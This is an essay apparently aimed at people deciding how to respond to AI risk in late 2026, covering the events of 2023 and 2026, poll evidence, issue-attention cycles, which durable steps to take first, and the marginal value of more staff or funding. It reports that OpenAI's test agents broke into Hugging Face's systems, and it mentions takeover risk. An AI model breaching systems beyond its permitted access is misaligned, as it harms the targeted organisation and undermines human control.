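# Practical steps for individuals and organisations once AI risk is a mainstream concern

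## How AI risk became a mainstream concern

AI risk here means the risk of very large harm from advanced artificial intelligence: people losing control of AI systems, people using them to cause a catastrophe and, in the worst case, human extinction. Some writers use the term more broadly. The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by current and former AI company employees, also included deeper inequality, manipulation and misinformation. AI safety is the research, policy and advocacy work that aims to reduce AI risk. Most of the debate is about the frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

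Before 2023 few people worked on AI risk, and many of those who did lived around San Francisco Bay. One of the older groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky believes everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, as described in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Others in the field came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good. Many people on the political left distrusted the safety researchers. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on the podcast ChinaTalk that critics of the AI industry saw them as part of "the same Silicon Valley tribe".

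### The 2023 statement and the first advice

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. CIO Dive, a trade publication, counted more than 300 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The same day, the Los Angeles Times published *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) and asked in the same headline whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

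A week or so later 80,000 Hours, which advises people on using their careers to do good, published *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream*. The article described politics as the main change. Joe Biden, Rishi Sunak and Emmanuel Macron had all met AI company leaders within a few months, and some kind of government action now looked likely, though it might make matters worse. The article also predicted that more people would enter the field sooner than previously expected, and on balance rated the problem slightly more pressing than before.

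80,000 Hours recommended four kinds of role:

- technical work on AI safety, where a great software engineer could help without being an expert in machine learning;
- information security, to keep the knowledge of how to build and run dangerous models out of the wrong hands;
- other jobs at AI companies, many of them non-technical, provided the person took care to avoid the risks of such work;
- jobs in government and policy, for people informed enough to give cautious advice as the systems grew more powerful.

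Readers who were not ready for any of these could take a relevant degree or an entry-level job and "get good at something helpful". 80,000 Hours had already been steering people towards AI risk, so its encouragement was unsurprising, but the article was more restrained than its title. The author guessed that fewer than half of his readers should work on AI risk, and he thought human extinction unlikely. The article's weak point today is its premise that "far too few people" worked on the problem, which described the situation in 2023.

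Public interest grew unevenly after that. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril. Neither departure drew as much attention from the wider public as a third did that autumn.

### July to November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said on a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows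 for safety slowdown* (2026) contrasted this remark with his record as a leading advocate of going faster.

On 28 July, staff of several rival companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Pacing the frontier means deliberately slowing the rate at which the most capable models improve. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted a policy specialist who had talked to many of them and found that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. They also wanted a third party to be able to check that every company complied, because a firm that slowed alone would lose ground to less careful rivals. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

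By 2 August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had reported 1,324 signatures, which is a lot of people but a small share of the workforce. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cited a rough count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff totals, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The list does not show what the employees who didn't sign think.

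The US administration responded in early August with a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework.

On Monday 7 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Nolan (2026) described in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* how two colleagues who were staying backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks,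 another team leader, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

The newsletter Understanding AI counted more than 170 million views of Coxon's post but could not say exactly why this resignation drew wide attention when earlier ones had not. Sun's explanation on ChinaTalk was that editors who had dismissed safety researchers' scenarios as speculation now had the example of a real company that had been hacked, and that the public was already angry about data centres. Her fellow guest Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, thought the breach unsurprising given what OpenAI had set its models to do, and he called the step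 from there to human extinction "a very, very big jump".

The heads of the companies spoke out next. On Saturday 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face breach and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support. Musk said "Dario is right", but neither he nor Altman had endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The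 Race They Started* noted.

OpenAI cancelled the release of an updated model on 28 September after it fell short in safety tests. The next day President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The promise is voluntary, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Trump called it morally binding. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quoted the text as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later.

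Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, after a campaign in which two rival groups with AI money spent well over $100 million. Public First, which favours stricter rules and counts Anthropic among its funders, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, whose funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They overstate Leading the Future's success, since many of its candidates held safe seats. They are also weak evidence of what voters think because, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler pointed out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, both groups largely withdrew from direct support in the general election.

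The AI issue before voters was mostly data centres. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about them, nearly all hostile, and more than 30 local measures to restrict them passed, according to the International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. But *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such bans, notes that 21 of those measures were in Ohio. Campaigners on AI risk have gained allies whose main complaint is about something else, and that may matter when the two groups want different laws.

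### The case that the alarm is overstated

On 14 September, Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, offered a milder interpretation, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years (Truthout, *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips the industry runs on, also called the risks overblown.

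Several scientists reject the extinction claim on its merits. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of his own AI company, has "zero concerns" about it, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called extinction by 2030 a fantasy and complained that constant talk of it had made real harms harder to deal with. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, defended Coxon against personal attacks and considered him a good witness to what people inside the companies think. But three years of training models does not settle whether those people are right.

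Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that predictions of extinction look like expert forecasts but are "better understood as prophecies", since each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his RAND colleagues had examined three routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. All three needed human action, and anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles, though the researchers accepted that the threat "cannot be ruled out". Hinton partly agrees with Vermeer. He told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". This is a good objection to planning around a precise figure, but it doesn't justify a confident estimate of zero, which would also rest on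 untestable assumptions.

How common the fear of extinction from AI appears among experts depends on what they are asked. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, the view that AI will lead to extinction is a fringe opinion in the industry. But Nolan noted that in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Both can be true, because many researchers who don't expect such an outcome still don't rule it out.

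Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that talk of agents that "escape" and "scheme" misdescribes computer processing, and she blames the Hugging Face breach on people "who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Someone worried about AI risk could accept nearly all of this, because their worry is that companies cannot reliably contain what they build, and Mitchell describes a company that failed to do so.

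Commentators also disagreed about who gains from warnings about AI risk. The Los Angeles Times columnist suspected "doom-bragging", a way of advertising a product's power, at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, in the newsletter Big Technology, called this implausible because calls for pauses threaten the growth that those share sales depend on. It added, however, that whistleblowers can build good careers on speaking out.

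Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a more specific charge after Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest, reports that Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" and spoke of "moat digging", meaning that firms already at the frontier might use the rules to keep others out. Trump, by contrast, thought the regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Ferguson's point holds even if the danger is real, because a proposal can both reduce AI risk and entrench its sponsors. Proposals therefore need checking for both effects.

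### Attention, money and access

By the end of September, AI safety suddenly had plenty of attention and money, both of which it had always been short of. Attention came first. Political scientists call it salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever they think about it. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold in the week of Coxon's post. Money followed, through election spending and small, unexpected donations such as the $40,000 that one individual gave to Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit funded mainly by grants.

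Politicians also became easier to reach. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). California's governor ordered an expert group to recommend stronger rules within two months. However, AI companies got some of the best access. King Charles hosted their leaders in Scotland, and the president of the European Commission said she would invite them to discuss pacing.

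This forces different decisions on different readers. A job-seeker has to judge whether to enter a field that many others are also entering. Employees of frontier companies must choose between staying quiet, pressing for change from inside and leaving. Researchers need to find questions that neither the newcomers nor the AI systems themselves will answer anyway. Funders have to work out which groups still lack money. Citizens and campaigners must decide what to ask of lawmakers, who are listening to them for now. Organisations with no part in building AI are already fielding questions. About half the customers of Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, raised worries about AI in calls that week, and its staff decided to review all their risk-management systems.

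## Judging how long the attention will last

Anyone deciding what to do about AI risk in December 2026 needs a rough idea of how long lawmakers, donors and the public will keep paying attention to it. Changing jobs takes months and passing a law can take years, so the public mood in September is a poor basis for deciding to attempt either. Most people turn first to opinion polls, which are easy to misread because many of them measure what people think about AI. Those opinions can stay the same for years while the importance people give the issue rises and falls.

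### What the polls measure

The best recent figures on public opinion come from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September, less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives figures of 67% for too quickly and 2% for too slowly but doesn't name the pollster, so AP-NORC's are safer to quote.

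Opinion was already at about this level during the first wave of concern. In August 2023 the polling firm YouGov found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, commissioned that poll. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, a YouGov poll for the Economist found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. The questions and samples differ, so the drop from 71% to 64% is not good evidence that people are less concerned. The three figures also don't show when AI risk became front-page news.

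Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. When Fox News polled voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful AI development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC offered a middle answer and a quarter of people chose it, which probably explains some of the difference between the two polls.

AI ranks much lower as a voting issue. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy. More supporters of Democratic candidates (54%) than Republican ones (34%) called it very important, although majorities in both parties told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast.

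The AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 people who voted in the November midterms, supports the same conclusion. About 6 in 10 thought AI would do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). Asked to name the single most important issue facing the country, about 4 in 10 voters in the same survey chose the economy and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including AI.

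Wiblin thinks AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth" biggest driver of the backlash against Republicans. That is possible, since an issue can turn some voters against a government without ranking high among voters as a whole. But it is his own estimate, and 80,000 Hours has long urged people to work on AI risk. The polls may even overstate concern about AI risk in the sense used here, because a voter who calls AI very important may be thinking of jobs or a nearby data centre. In Pew's poll, 61% of voters disliked leaders who support building data centres near them.

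### A finding that points the other way

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to involve the public in debates about AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. If that is right, the public was losing interest in the central worry about AI risk just before the events of 2026.

Other polls make this hard to accept at face value. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Both results could be true, because Fox polled only Americans and asked about AI in general, and people may have become more worried about jobs but less worried about control. But CBS and YouGov asked 2,051 American adults a question closer to Seismic's between 16 and 18 September. Most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people,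 according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Seismic's figures predate that autumn, so part of the difference may be a real recovery in concern.

A fall of 31 points in two years is also very large for a question of this kind. Pollsters can produce one by accident, for example by asking people in one year whether something concerns them and in another to choose their concerns from a list. Anyone using the Seismic figure should first check that both surveys used the same question and answer options in the same countries. Until then, the figure is little more than a reason to doubt how deep the concern goes.

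### Two accounts of how attention moves

The economist Anthony Downs described in 1972 what he called the issue-attention cycle. His example was the American public's sudden interest in the environment, and he divided the cycle into five stages:

1. The problem exists and may be severe. Specialists are alarmed but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alerts the public, and alarm comes with great confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
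3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue enters its own second stage.
5. The problem settles into a long twilight of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that agencies and programmes set up during the second stage usually outlive the excitement and go on having some effect, and that the problem keeps more attention than it had before. The environment is an example. More than fifty years later, 41% of voters in the Pew survey called environment and climate policy very important to their vote, close to the figure for AI.

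Anthony Downs expected public attention to a problem to rise and then fade when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is no longer exciting. AI fits the second condition well. It is less clear that AI fits the other two, because it may affect most people's work and AI companies keep producing news. That doubt is the best argument that attention will last longer this time.

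The political scientist John Kingdon focused more on officials' attention than on the public's. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly separate streams: problems that officials have recognised, proposals that specialists have often spent years refining, and the politics of elections, public mood and changes of government. A policy window opens when an event in the problem or politics stream gives advocates a chance to join all three. The window closes when officials believe they have dealt with the problem, when they have tried and failed, when the people in office change, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready.

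Both kinds of opening came in the second half of 2026, with a shock in July and an election in November. Kingdon also warns against considering only public interest. A few determined legislators can keep working on an issue after the public loses interest, and a voluntary agreement can close a policy window early if officials treat it as a solution.

### What lasted from 2023

The first wave of attention had cooled by late 2024, according to Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, which comes from an investment firm that backs AI companies. Many of the most dramatic predictions had not come true, and governments had already done part of what the safety camp wanted. AI companies needed to make money and had seen in California what regulation might cost them. They were also adjusting to the likely return of Donald Trump. This is close to Downs's third and fourth stages, and it took between a year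 and eighteen months.

| Product of the first wave | What kept it going | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Public money and specialist staff | Still testing frontier models; renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | A decision by the executive branch | Survives under a new name and with a changed brief |
| Biden's executive order on AI (October 2023) | The president's signature | Gone since January 2025 |
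| Company commitments to the White House (July 2023) | The companies' word | Never binding; several firms made new voluntary promises in September 2026 |
| International summits (from November 2023) | Willing host governments | Went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with less emphasis on safety |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Nothing, since it never took effect | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Statute | In force since January 2026 |

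The executive order was the most ambitious American measure on the list and the easiest to remove. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI Rules* (2025), from the left-leaning news site Common Dreams, called the safety steps he had rolled back "meager".

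The British institute did better. A Conservative government founded it and a Labour one kept it, and by then its staff had skills that a ministry could not easily replace. Its American counterpart also survived a change of party, but Wiblin, who calls the present body CAISSI, was still arguing in November 2026 that Congress should fund it properly. An institution can survive and still lose much of its purpose, so survival alone is a lenient test of whether attention has lasted.

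In California, SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the big technology companies either opposed it or lobbied to weaken it. The governor vetoed it but set up an expert group, whose report helped shape SB 53, a narrower transparency law. SB 53 passed a year later, after public alarm had faded, which Downs's cycle would not predict. Kingdon's account explains it better, because the bill's sponsor had stayed in office and specialists had spent the quiet period improving the proposal.

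### Which steps to take first

Seven cases are too few to establish a law of politics, but they support a working rule. The steps to take first are those that would be hard to start in a year when the issue gets little attention, but would continue through such a year if already under way.

Statutes usually outlast public attention, because repeal needs a new majority. So do institutions with their own staff and budget, grants that commit money for several years, and contracts. A donor's signed three-year pledge to a good recipient, made now, is therefore worth more than the same sum promised a year at a time. A company that buys AI systems can write a duty to report incidents into its next supplier contract, and the duty will bind the supplier even after the company's directors have turned to other concerns.

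Public pledges, petitions and media campaigns fade as attention declines, so they are most valuable when they lead to something more lasting. Technical research and learning a skill do not depend on the news, so people already doing such work have little reason to drop it just because AI risk is getting attention.

Drafting legislation is a partial exception, since it is easier when attention is low but most useful when attention is high. Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind, or overriding his veto, will take another demonstration at least as shocking as the last. He argues that if willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater, many people should be writing excellent legislation now. He also expects that after such an event the typical legislator involved in the debate would know less about AI and the public would be angrier, which would make it a poor time to start drafting.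 The multiples are guesses, but the advice holds even if they are much smaller.

A serious objection to putting durable steps first is that mistakes last too. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act with support from both parties. The act made it illegal to break digital locks, in many cases even when the person infringed no copyright, and researchers have complained ever since that it discourages work on computer security. A fixed date for review would reduce this danger, but it would also give opponents a second chance. Passing a law also does not guarantee that it will last. European lawmakers have already delayed and trimmed parts of the EU's AI Act.

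### Signs that attention is fading

Polls on whether AI is moving too fast are nearly useless as a warning, since the answer was about 70% in the first wave and again in May 2026, before the second. Better signs are these:

- AI falls in the ranking when Pew or another pollster next asks voters which issues matter to them.
- Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI return to their level before Coxon's post and stay there after new incidents.
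- Officials start citing the voluntary accord of September 2026 as proof that they have dealt with the problem.
- Congress holds hearings but no bill text follows, or budgets pass without money for the bodies that are supposed to do the testing.
- Debate moves from the danger to the cost of acting, especially the cost of falling behind China.
- Governments take "safety" out of the names of institutes and summits, as Britain, the United States and the summit hosts did after the first wave.

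The argument about what reducing AI risk would require people to give up deserves watching most closely, because in Downs's scheme it comes before public interest declines. Many Americans are already receptive to it. In the CBS News poll, most wanted AI development slowed, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China.

If the second wave lasts as long as the first, it will fade some time between autumn 2027 and early 2028. A single precedent is weak evidence, and another serious incident would renew the attention. Still, a year is a sensible period to plan around. Anything that needs an attentive public or legislature should be under way by the end of 2027, and nothing essential should depend on the attention lasting longer.

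### If 2027 passes quietly

Some of the warnings now have dates. After a November report on how fast AI was improving at AI research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline scenario for the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Paul Christiano spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". If these dates pass without such events, many people will conclude that the alarm was false.

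In 2023, some people in the field feared that the warnings about AI had succeeded too early. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians who had spoken up would look foolish. The real danger might then arrive when it was hardest to persuade people a second time. Those who worried about this advised colleagues to be open about not knowing the date, to avoid gloating over a debate they might lose again, and to stay on good terms with critics who worked on nearer harms such as discrimination.

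Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so nobody would think the early concern silly. Events so far support this reply. People mocked the 2023 predictions when interest in them cooled, but the mockery did not prevent a much larger wave of concern three years later. That wave depended on a real security breach, though, and it would be rash to count on another next time.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is himself worried about AI risk, wrote in November 2026 that people should be ready for upheaval in 2027 and also for life to still be mostly normal in 2029. One quiet year does not refute a forecast given as a probability. If the year is quiet, he thinks people who gave such forecasts should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Trump a real chance when others gave him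 almost none.

The arithmetic supports him, within limits. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe in 2027 at 10% and another at 1%, and an observer trusts them equally. The first forecaster has given a 90% chance of a quiet year and the second 99%, so after a quiet year the observer should give the first 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48% of their trust, down from 50%. Had the first forecaster said 90% instead of 10%, that share would have fallen to about 9%. If the first forecaster repeats the 10% every year, five quiet years bring the share down to about 38%. Forecasters can therefore still be discredited when they give probabilities, and those who keep giving high ones should expect to lose credibility as quiet years pass.

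This will not settle the matter in public, because most people never hear the number, and even the "could" in Coxon's warning is easily lost in retelling. Anyone who speaks or lobbies on the subject can reduce the damage by publishing a probability with its date, and by asking only for measures that would still make sense if 2029 turned out to be an ordinary year, such as outside testing of frontier models. A law justified only by the claim that disaster will come in 2027 would not qualify, and its sponsors would have to defend it in 2028.

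## Estimating what one more person or dollar adds

Someone who expects public attention to last about a year still has to work out whether their time or money would change anything. A surge of interest brings in other workers and donors, so each newcomer is a smaller part of the whole. But it also makes officials and companies more willing to act, so the same work may achieve more.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

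80,000 Hours judges problems by three measures. Scale is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it. Solvability, also called tractability, is how much progress a given amount of extra work would produce.

Its June 2023 article applied these to AI risk and reached no conclusion on whether the scale of the risk had gone up or down. It predicted that newcomers would make the problem less neglected, but said the problem had also become more solvable because people were, for the moment, easier to persuade. Its guess was that solvability had risen more than neglectedness had fallen, and it described a reversal within a few years as very plausible.

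He gave no figures, but a simple model shows what his guess implies. Suppose that each doubling of a field's resources brings the same benefit, because people do the most promising work first. Then

benefit = k × ln(R)

where R is the field's yearly resources, ln is the natural logarithm, and k measures how much good a proportional increase in resources does. The value of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, k/R. Scale and solvability are both part of k, and neglectedness is 1/R. On this model, the author was guessing that k had grown by a larger proportion than R.

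Suppose resources rise from $200 million to $1 billion a year. R is now five times as large, so an extra dollar keeps its old value only if k has also risen fivefold. If k has only doubled, an extra dollar is worth 40% of what it was. It may still be well spent, since a donor who thought AI safety ten times better than the next-best cause before the boom should still think it four times better.

For lobbying, k almost certainly rose in autumn 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* relays an account by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington after Coxon's resignation to meet one member of Congress, about six came with questions. Voters' priorities changed less. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole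 previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Better access to Congress also does not make alignment research easier, so a single k for the whole field is too crude.

### How many people and how much money

R is also hard to estimate. *Field Building Analysis*, an online reference page compiled from other people's estimates, has the broadest totals. The best source on safety staff inside the AI companies is Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies would not give Mint's columnist any numbers, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to look for the staff.

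| What | Figure | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on AI safety | About 1,100 full-time equivalents: 600 technical, 500 other | September 2025 | An analyst listed about 115 organisations and estimated the staff of each |
| Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | 373 of more than 11,000 | 2026 | Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles |
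| Funding from outside the companies' own budgets | $110–130 million a year | 2024 | A sum of estimates for each type of funder |
| Safety research inside AI companies | More than $500 million a year | 2024 | A rough estimate |

The two counts of people overlap. The broad one includes about 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, while Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there. The broad count also misses academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. Three of the four companies told Mint that its figures were too low but offered no others. Glass.ai had already included temporary fellows and people with vague job titles. If the broad count kept growing at its earlier rates (21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest), it would have reached nearly 1,400 by September 2026, before anyone joined because of Coxon.

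The funding figures have gone out of date faster. *Field Building Analysis* calls the 2024 total philanthropic, but that total includes about $32 million from governments and $8 million from companies. In February 2026 the British government announced that more than £27 million, part of it from OpenAI, was available for about 60 alignment projects (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant. Public First spent over $63 million on the midterms. Together, those three sums roughly equal all the outside funding of 2024, though the grants may cover several years. Stan also describes much larger donations that depend on two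 AI companies going public.

Anyone using the formula should therefore assume that R could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

### When the formula fails

The logarithmic model cannot be right at the start of a field, because it implies that the first dollar is almost infinitely valuable. Returns often rise at first. A research group needs a leader, computing power and a few colleagues before it produces much, so its fifth member may add more than its second.

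The model also fails when something other than money is scarce. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, describes three rounds of recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety groups among others. In 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 many good organisations were outgrowing what the fund could support. A dollar probably gained value over this period because more people could use it well, whereas under the formula it should have lost value as the field grew, unless k kept pace. The field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had a different bottleneck. It judged that it had spent too slowly in 2024, and it had trouble hiring senior people to assess technical grants.

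Votes are another exception, because a bill either passes or fails. If a bill needs 51 votes, raising its support from 20 to 25 doesn't change the result of that vote, but raising it from 50 to 51 does. Nobody knows the exact count in advance, so to estimate what lobbying is worth, a lobbyist has to multiply the chance that it changes the result by the value of the law. That chance is highest in close contests, where opponents also spend the most.

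### Counterfactual impact and replaceability

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, grant or action. It can be much smaller than the total result suggests. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, found that 123 of 342 people from its 2022 course were working full-time in the field. By its own estimate, only 20 of them would not have been there without the course. At about $440 a student, the course cost about $1,200 for each graduate in the field but $7,500 for each one it added.

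A person is replaceable in a job to the extent that someone else would have done it about as well. Suppose a newcomer's work would be worth 100 and the runner-up's 90. Taking the job adds 10, plus whatever the runner-up achieves elsewhere instead, minus whatever the newcomer gave up to take it. If the employer had no acceptable runner-up, all 100 count. Similarly, a gift to a project that a large foundation would have funded anyway mostly saves the foundation money.

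In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety* (30 November 2026), Luisa Rodriguez argued that most of the urgent work was badly understaffed because organisations couldn't find the right people. If so, those people are hard to replace. Rodriguez works for 80,000 Hours and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of its biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommended. Her evidence applies mainly to people who already understand the field and can direct their own work, and does not show that the field is short of beginners.

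Comparative advantage helps decide which work someone should leave to others. Suppose Ana is worth 10 in research and 9 in operations, the work of keeping an organisation running, while Ben is worth 8 in research and 2 in operations. Ana is better at both, but together they produce 17 if she runs operations and Ben does research, and only 12 if they swap. So 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* suggests looking for the "AI safety version" of one's present job. Its writer had been an editor working mostly on religion and medieval history.

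Comparative advantage can also change when someone's old work loses value. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding an institute for AI safety research and hopes to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027. They give up less by switching to safety research now that AI is solving many of the problems they would otherwise have worked on.

### Crowded and empty corners

In a report commissioned by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Michael Dickens looked for neglected work and chose advocacy over research. By one estimate from LinkedIn data, three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for it. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of the report, funding for turning safety ideas into law and practice is less than a tenth of research funding. Field-wide figures like these are of little use to someone choosing between particular jobs.

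If k were the same for both, a dollar for advocacy would do more than ten times as much as a dollar for research. Dickens uses this kind of reasoning elsewhere in the report, but says only that cost-effectiveness "maybe" varies inversely with the money already invested. An area may also be neglected because the work is difficult or does little good. If k for advocacy were a third of k for research, a dollar for advocacy would do only a little over three times as much. Dickens had no background in policy and spent three months on the report, so the ratios are more useful as a reason to investigate advocacy than as a measure of its value.

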